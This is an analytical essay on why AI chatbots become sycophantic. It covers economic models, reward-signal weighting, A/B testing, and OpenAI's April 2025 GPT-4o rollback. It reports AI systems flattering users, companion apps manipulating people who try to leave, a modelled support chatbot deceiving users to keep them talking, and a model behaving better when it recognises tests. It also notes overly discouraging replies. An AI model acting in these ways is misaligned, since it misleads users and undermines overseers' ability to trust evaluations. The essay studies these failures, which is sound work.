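This differs from the newspaper example because the answer is an amount instead of a choice between two options. The exaggeration continues even if users check every answer. But if they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the safest answer moves toward what they already believe, and the company's best policy becomes sycophantic for at least some answers. This happens because agreement attracts less scrutiny, even though nobody in the model rewards it.

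In the model, sycophancy also varies by topic. It disappears where a chatbot has almost no useful information and where it is about as reliable as advertised. The risk lies between these extremes, for example when a company promotes its chatbot's skill at mathematics and a user asks it about a lease. Cheng and Reshidi take users' checking habits as given, so the theory depends on whether people do check surprising answers more. If they do, checking some welcome answers too would weaken the incentive for sycophancy.

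### A worked example

A small model can show how users' choices might lead to a product they would reject on reflection. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let *s* be how much unwarranted agreement a chatbot offers. Agreement gives the user pleasure of *vs* now and costs *cs*² later, for instance through a quarrel that lasts longer than it had to. Users notice only a share *β* of the later cost when they choose:

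true benefit = *vs* − *cs*²

benefit as users see it = *vs* − *βcs*²

Users choose the product with an agreement level of *s* = *v* ÷ (2*βc*), so competing companies supply it. On reflection, users would want *s* = *v* ÷ (2*c*). If *v* and *c* are both 1 and *β* is 0.6, companies supply an agreement level of 0.83 when 0.5 would be best, and the true benefit is 0.14 instead of 0.25.

A company that tries out different versions and keeps whichever one users prefer will end up at 0.83, even if it doesn't intend to or know why. Users may care much more about speed or price than agreement, but if agreement costs the company nothing to supply, even a slight preference for it is enough to affect the design, as long as the company can detect that preference.

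The size of the loss depends heavily on *β*:

true benefit at the level users choose = *v*² ÷ (4*c*) × (2*β* − 1) ÷ *β*²

If users notice 90% of the later harm, they lose only about 1% of the possible benefit. If they notice less than half of the harm, they end up worse off than with a chatbot that never agrees more than it should.

Nobody has measured *β* for chatbots, but a planned experiment may come close. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026), registered in May, will have 800 Americans rate an AI's answers to questions they have already answered themselves. Some will learn the correct answer before they rate the AI's, and others only afterward. People who rate first may like an answer that agrees with theirs because they think it is correct. If people like such an answer even when they know it is wrong, they must value agreement for its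 own sake.

### Honest products and harm to others

Some users do recognize the full harm of a chatbot's agreement. They want an agreement level of 0.5 and would gain 0.11 units of benefit by switching to a chatbot that offers it. If one unit is worth $20 a month, each would pay about $2.20 more a month, so an honest chatbot that costs an extra $1 million a month to run would need about 450,000 of these users to cover that cost.

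A personality setting inside an existing chatbot would cost much less than a separate product. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that some companies already offer a menu of them. A research group at MIT is testing whether the right level of sycophancy differs from person to person. The group distinguishes between numerical sycophancy, which moves the content of an answer toward the user's belief, and verbal sycophancy, such as praise and reassurance. A nervous new employee might benefit from encouragement but would still need the correct sales figures.

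An honest option wouldn't help users who notice 60% of the downside, because they would see the switch from 0.83 to 0.5 as a loss of 0.07 and stay where they are.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about competition in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They describe a doctor who consults several AI models, each biased toward a different manufacturer's drugs. The biases cancel out because one manufacturer's gain is another's loss. They prove that, under that condition, a doctor who tries all the models and picks the most useful one does about as well as with a perfectly unbiased model.

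Neither part of the argument transfers easily to flattery. If every company gains from telling the woman that she was right, the biases all point the same way and can't cancel out. The argument also depends on her choosing by her true benefit, but in the worked example most users choose by how the benefit looks at the time.

The model also has to include the harm to other people, such as the sister. Suppose it comes to 0.3 × *s*.

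| Agreement level | Benefit as most users see it | True benefit to users | True benefit minus harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.14 | −0.11 |

Users who notice all the harm to themselves still choose 0.5, although 0.35 is best when the sister's interests are counted too. At 0.83, agreement does more harm than good overall. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) similarly argues that competition between sources of information can make a person's decisions more accurate without raising total welfare, because what is best for the person deciding may be bad for others.

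### Has competition made chatbots more agreeable?

The best evidence so far suggests that this demand hasn't made AI models more sycophantic, at least since 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described an economic decision, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and indicated which way the user was leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, but this slant showed no significant trend from 2024 onward, with an estimated change of −0.24 percentage points a year. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) notes that the newest models are less sycophantic on recent benchmarks.

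Users don't seem to want more sycophancy either. Conlon and Schwardmann also had about 1,500 Americans discuss decisions like these with an ordinary chatbot and with a more sycophantic version. In the ordinary version, 62% of the chatbot's arguments supported the user's side, compared with 77% in the sycophantic one. People found the sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference could be chance. They cared more about the underlying model, choosing the newer GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o by 5.6 points.

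These results don't show that the current level of agreement is good for users. In the worked example, users who have a chatbot at 0.83 don't want one at 0.9 because they already have as much agreement as they want. The level stays at 0.83, even though 0.5 would serve them better. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise suggest that companies may already have matched their models to users' tastes.

Conlon and Schwardmann's other results give more reason to think the harm is limited. The ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push people further in the direction they already leaned. The chatbot also made answers to questions with a correct solution more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. It slanted its advice, but people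 still learned something from the facts and counterarguments it included.

The more sycophantic version had no clear effect, so agreement did cancel out much of the benefit. The decisions were also unfamiliar and involved small sums of money. People have more pride at stake in a family quarrel, and a chatbot has fewer facts to offer about one, so the results apply better to financial advice than to the birthday quarrel.

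### How companies earn their money

Subscribers usually pay the same fee however much they use a chatbot, while the company pays for the computing power behind each message. The company therefore has little reason to prolong conversations for their own sake. It needs subscribers to feel that the chatbot has been worth the money when the next payment is due. If they pay monthly, they have time to find out that some of its advice was bad, which should favor honesty, although they may also renew because they enjoy talking to it.

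Advertising gives companies more reason to want people's time, and it is growing quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on August 31 that ads in ChatGPT were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after their launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate rose from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though that peak may not last.

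$3 billion a year works out to $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Someone paying $20 a month brings in the same revenue as 96 of those users, so the company has more to gain from turning free users into subscribers than from keeping them online for a few more minutes. That could change if advertising keeps growing at this pace.

Economic models of chatbot advertising also stress the value of keeping users. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) finds that a company should show an ad only if the ad earns more than the company would gain later by not showing it, and only to users who don't mind ads much. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that ads can pay for a useful service for people who would otherwise get none, while some users on other plans end up worse off. Neither result concerns sycophancy directly.

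Ads could encourage agreement in another way. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a system that uses several turns of conversation to infer what a person wants. A chatbot that people like confiding in would give such a system more information. But *Monetizing Intelligence* notes that privacy concerns can lead users to withhold information, so ads may also make people confide less.

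Advertisers also want sales, and more conversation doesn't guarantee them. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that several ad agencies complained about poor results days before OpenAI's August announcement. There is no direct evidence yet that advertising has made ChatGPT more agreeable.

Companion apps have the strongest reason to supply validation, because the relationship itself is the product. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. Some of these apps try to stop people from leaving. In experiments described in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people sent up to 14 times as many messages after a manipulative reply to their goodbye as after a neutral one. They kept writing out of curiosity and anger.

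Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, modeled an emotional support chatbot whose developer profits whenever a user keeps talking. Suppose 30% of users need support, and people continue only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that they need it. The most profitable chatbot tells everyone who needs support that they do, and says the same to a share of those who are fine:

share misled = 0.3 ÷ 0.7 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 43%

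Half of the people the chatbot tells that they need support really do, which is just enough to keep them all talking, so 60% of users continue instead of 30%. If people had to be 70% sure they needed support before they continued, the chatbot could mislead only 18% of those who are fine, so skeptical users are misled less often.

In Pahuja and colleagues' scoring of outcomes, users would score higher on average with an honest chatbot (0.50) than with the deceptive one (0.35). They conclude that the deception doesn't make users worse off, but this is true only compared with having no chatbot.

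Business customers have the most to lose from flattery. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* describes a study of an AI agent that assessed potential customers for a sales team. When a sales representative contradicted the company's records, the agent nearly always accepted the representative's claim. A business that wastes money on worthless leads has reason to demand a better agent or switch to a competitor's.

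The person who pays for an AI may not be the person who talks to it. A sales representative may like an agreeable agent and rate it highly, while its agreeableness harms the employer. A business can correct for this by testing the agent against company records instead of asking staff whether they like it.

### Reputation, lawsuits and laws

Flattery can damage a company's reputation if users notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examines comments from ChatGPT users, many of whom believed that OpenAI had made the chatbot agreeable on purpose to keep them engaged. Some stopped using it for anything except practical tasks.

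Concern for reputation probably deters blatant flattery more than mild flattery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic. They quickly spotted extreme sycophancy and became skeptical, but a subtler chatbot could still lead some of them into false beliefs. A company that cares only about its reputation might therefore make its chatbot as agreeable as it can without users noticing.

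Courts could make companies pay for some of the harm that users overlook. LaMontagne notes that stories of psychosis and self-harm linked to AI have led to lawsuits against AI companies. Private plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions or suicide and that its safeguards were inadequate. In 2025 OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT.

In the worked example, liability can correct users' mistakes. If a company has to pay a share *ℓ* of the later cost to users, its best choice becomes:

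*s* = *v* ÷ (2*c*(*β* + *ℓ*))

When users notice 60% of the cost, making the company pay the other 40% lowers the agreement level from 0.83 to 0.5. The level would fall to 0.35 only if the company also paid for the harm to other people.

Real liability is much less precise. Lawsuits tend to follow severe and visible harm, such as a suicide, and plaintiffs have to show that the chatbot contributed to it. This gives companies a strong reason to improve how chatbots respond in a crisis, but little reason to make them less agreeable about everyday disputes. Fear of lawsuits could also lead companies to make chatbots too cautious to comfort someone who needs it.

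State laws have a similar focus. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. Companies must also regularly remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The reminders may shorten some conversations, but the law doesn't require a chatbot to be fair to someone outside the conversation. If the woman sides with the chatbot against her sister and the two lose touch for a year, neither sister is likely to have a case.

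## How do product metrics reward an AI for agreeing?

Companies adjust their chatbots partly by tracking signs that users are pleased, such as a thumbs-up, a preference for one of two answers or a return visit. People tend to rate agreement a little higher, so changes that make a chatbot more agreeable tend to score well. The harm from bad advice usually comes after the conversation, and these measures don't capture it. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on results like these and released a version of ChatGPT so flattering that the company began withdrawing it within days.

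### From a thumbs-up to a new model

Suppose the woman who quarreled with her sister asks ChatGPT whether she was wrong, reads that anyone would have lost their temper, and clicks the thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such clicks can affect later versions. In one stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt. The company scores them with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

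A lot depends on how much weight each signal gets. In an invented example, the company scores answers from 0 to 1. A candid reply to the woman gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from a signal based on users' ratings, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings have a weight of *w*, the totals are:

candid reply = 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.5 × *w*

flattering reply = 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w*

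When the weight *w* is 0.1, the candid reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63, but at 0.4 the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.68. The ranking switches at one third, so a company could raise the weight several times with the candid reply still ahead, and then one more small increase could put the flattering reply first.

Companies can also train a preference model, a second AI that predicts which answers people would prefer. It can score answers nobody has rated, so some people's taste for agreement can influence the replies everyone else gets. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites 2023 research in which Anthropic found that preference models often favored convincing sycophantic answers.

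Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test and compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Each step between a user's click and the launch decision loses some information.

| Step | What the company learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The reply pleased someone enough to click | What everyone else thought, and whether the reply was fair to the sister |
| Return visit | The user had a reason to come back | Whether the reason was good advice, habit or having nobody else to ask |
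| Training | Which answers score highest on the combined signals | Any quality that no signal covers |
| A/B test | Which version users prefer and use more | What users did after they closed the chat |
| Launch decision | Whether the measured results improved | Problems that testers sensed but couldn't put a number on |

Return visits are especially hard to interpret because retention metrics don't distinguish satisfied users from people who come back because they lack other support. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 adults in the United States who used general chatbots for emotional support. Many worried about becoming dependent or hearing only their own side, but kept using the chatbots because other support was too expensive or unavailable. One said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through".

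### What a large test can detect

Suppose a company gives a more agreeable version of its chatbot to 10 million people and compares them with 10 million who keep the current one. Weekly retention is 60% for the current version and 60.5% for the new one. That half a percentage point is 50,000 people, and the company can be almost certain that the gain is real:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10,000,000) ≈ 0.04 percentage points

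OpenAI describes its tests as small. With 100,000 people per version, the margin of error would be 0.43 points, so the same gain would be barely detectable.

Roughly seven in every thousand conversations with Claude are about relationships. If the same share of people in this test ask about a quarrel, that is 70,000 people in each group. If the agreeable version lowers the share of them who apologize from 50% to 45%, 3,500 fewer people apologize, and the test results don't include this. Some of those 3,500 may be among the 50,000 extra users who came back, since an unresolved quarrel gives them more to talk about.

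The company could find this out with a survey. Asking about 1,600 people in each group who had discussed a quarrel would give it roughly an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop. That is less than 3% of the 70,000, so there are enough people to ask. But a survey costs money, and someone at the company has to decide that apologies matter, whereas usage logs provide retention figures almost for free.

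### The update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over April 24 and 25, 2025. The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

According to their report, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI by that spring. Engineers built many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day.

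OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model, an informal step it calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought this one seemed slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If their sources are right, the company had a clearer warning than its own account suggests.

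OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI followed the A/B results despite the testers' doubts, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

Users began complaining immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

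Test users had liked the version that drew a public backlash. The critics may not have been typical, and many other users may have been happy with it. People in an A/B test also see only their own conversations, so praise may have lost its appeal once users could compare replies online and see that ChatGPT was calling many of them geniuses.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

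Going back one version didn't remove the problem. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version the company had just restored. That version was also better at math, science and coding than its predecessor, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

By November 2025, the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot was to blame, but they suggest that an A/B test could easily miss serious harm. Even if the true number were a thousand times higher, or 50,000 of 800 million weekly users, a test group of 100,000 would include only about six of them.

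### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with the newly released GPT-5, which was less validating. Consumers got no transition period (Willison, 2025). Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

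The protest was partly a demand for warmth. According to OpenAI (2026), some paying users said they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", but some also needed time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas to another model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* offers a more mundane explanation, that people hate changes to a product they use every day. Warmth is also different from agreement, though GPT-4o offered plenty of both.

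OpenAI responded by giving GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and letting users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

That figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o. After August, only paying users had access to it, and they had to select it themselves. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that GPT-4o had about 100,000 remaining users, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. The true number may be higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each day.

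The remaining users were unusually attached to GPT-4o. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Some began building their own copies through OpenAI's API, where the model was still available. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o left ChatGPT on the planned date.

A company that counts returning users gives each person the same weight, however strongly they feel. The retirement shows that OpenAI could turn down intense demand from 0.1% of users. A faint preference for agreement among hundreds of millions of people would be much more expensive to resist, and it can decide which version becomes the default.

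### Does OpenAI aim for engagement?

OpenAI says it doesn't try to hold people's attention. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what [they] came for", and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked.

In the same statement, OpenAI says it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. A man who asks for three minutes of reassurance about his marriage every morning spends little time with ChatGPT but still counts as a daily user. OpenAI could therefore sincerely ignore time spent and still reward a model for agreeing with him.

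Reports from late 2025 suggest that daily use remained a priority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October. He told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click feedback, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). Someone who had worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that the earlier shift to user feedback had brought a "wow" increase in daily users. Altman reportedly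 believed that OpenAI had since dealt with the worst side effects and could keep the benefit.

These reports rely partly on unnamed employees. A goal of more daily users doesn't imply a plan to flatter people, because faster answers or new features could also meet it. Most importantly, the reports suggest that feedback-based training increased usage, so OpenAI risked losing some of that usage by giving it up.

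User feedback has continued to affect how ChatGPT talks. OpenAI's 2026 release notes say that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. Those changes could mean less flattery as easily as more, because users also complained about flattery.

### Delayed goodbyes and public rankings

In experiments reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, manipulative replies to people saying goodbye to a companion app kept them writing, but also made them more inclined to leave the app for good. A company that measured messages per conversation would consider the tactic a success, but might not if it measured how many users remained after three months.

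An app could instead measure how long a conversation continues after the user says goodbye, and treat a long time as a fault. This would not require a survey. General chatbots could use the measure too, since Vecchione and colleagues list weak ways of ending a conversation among the features that keep people relying on chatbots.

Public rankings add an incentive from outside the company. On the best-known site, which began as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, using a scale on which:

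lead in points = 400 × log₁₀(share of votes won ÷ share lost)

If a more pleasing style wins 55% of votes between two otherwise equal models, it adds about 35 points to the model's rating. That can move the model up several places when the top scores are close.

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customized for conversation in LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. Its answers were often long, chatty and full of emoji, and it reached second place. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. This is good evidence that style can win votes, but weaker evidence about sycophancy, because a chatty answer can still disagree with the voter.

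The site can adjust its scores for length and formatting. Adjusting for agreement is harder, because someone would first have to decide which answers agreed too much. Like the woman clicking thumbs-up, people voting on answers to a personal question vote before they have tried the advice.

### Training against the incentive

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add a sycophancy test to its launch process and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models before release. By August 2025, it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness. It had also begun reminding people to take breaks during long sessions, which limits time spent but doesn't address agreement.

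OpenAI said that when someone faces a serious personal decision, such as whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and go through the pros and cons instead of giving a verdict. This avoids simply endorsing a plan, but the user still supplies all the facts, so the list can be one-sided.

Most of the evidence on results is about mental health. A Stanford team and Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million people among 800 million weekly users.

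Anthropic has described in more detail how it trained Claude to be less sycophantic. Its researchers identified how users push back in conversations where Claude tends to give in, then used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded them on how well they followed the company's written principles, without counting the user's approval.

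The researchers then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. The new models had to treat the earlier replies as their own and continue from there, which makes it harder to change course. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell on other subjects. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the drop came from the new training data, because a lot else changed between the two models.

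The rate halved in deliberately difficult conversations, so the everyday rate for relationships didn't necessarily fall from 25% to 12.5%. The test also used conversations in which earlier models had failed, which may have favored the newer one. And because Claude helped grade both the training and the test, both could have missed a form of flattery that Claude doesn't recognize. Still, the drop on subjects outside the training scenarios is encouraging because it suggests that the model learned something more general than how to talk about relationships.

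The conversations in this test came from people who had clicked a feedback button. OpenAI had used clicks like these as a reward, which taught its model to seek approval. Anthropic used the conversations people shared to find replies that were too agreeable, including any that users had liked. The same button can therefore support either kind of training, depending on whether the company uses a click as a reward or as a reason to review the conversation.

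Reducing sycophancy can go too far, and a company that tracks only sycophancy would miss this. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a safety report from June 2026, Anthropic said that sycophancy was markedly lower than in Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, had become slightly more common.

According to the same report, the model could largely tell tests from real use. A model that is more candid when it recognizes a test will score better than its ordinary behavior warrants. Anthropic had found only modest effects from this so far, but real conversations are more reliable evidence.

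Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives little sign of further improvement in this area. The model's results on user wellbeing were broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. These results cover more than sycophancy, so they might not show a change in flattery alone.

None of these results shows whether the retrained models lost users. If they didn't, companies may lose little by making their models agree less, and competition is a weaker excuse for not doing so than it seems.

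### Better things to measure

A company could ask for ratings later. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people at first found the warm chatbots more engaging, but most of that lead was gone by the end. A company that used the later ratings would reward warmth about a third as much as one that used the early ratings. Asking people about a piece of advice a week or two after they got it would also give them time to try it.

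Delayed ratings have flaws too. People forget what the chatbot told them, and those who have stopped using it may not answer. A user can also be content with bad advice if they never see the harm it did. If the woman and her sister both stay silent, the woman won't find out that one phone call would have ended the quarrel.

Companies could ask users more directly about outcomes, such as whether they made the call and how it went. Anthropic has suggested interviewing users after they receive guidance. To learn whether the chatbot made a difference, a company would have to compare groups that used different versions of it, because people who follow advice may differ from those who don't.

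It would also have to choose the outcome carefully. More apologies would usually be good in a dispute like the birthday quarrel, but a model trained to increase them could end up blaming people whose partners hit them.

Regret avoids some of this problem because it lets users judge the result by their own standards. A company might ask, "Looking back, are you glad you used the chatbot for this?" and count only returning users who say yes:

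satisfied retention = retention × (1 − share with regrets)

In the earlier example, suppose 10% of returning users regret using the current version and 12% regret using the more agreeable one. The current version then scores 54.0% (0.60 × 0.90) and the agreeable one 53.2% (0.605 × 0.88). The agreeable version still has 50,000 more returning users, but about 76,000 fewer who return without regret. A rise in regret from 10% to 10.8% would cancel the gain in retention.

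Measuring regret still leaves out the sister's interests. A company could include them by giving the chatbot each woman's account of the quarrel and recording whether it clears both of blame. Naveed and Fain used a similar measure, which rose sharply as their chatbot became more sycophantic. A company can run this test before releasing the model, but a chatbot could also pass by refusing to take sides when one person is clearly at fault.

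Any of these measures will become less reliable once a company trains on it. A model rewarded for low regret could learn to recommend whatever people are least likely to look back on, such as doing nothing. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping at least one measure out of training and using it only as a check. They also have to be willing to stop a release that fails the check. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong with the April update, but the company launched it because the users in its A/B test liked it.
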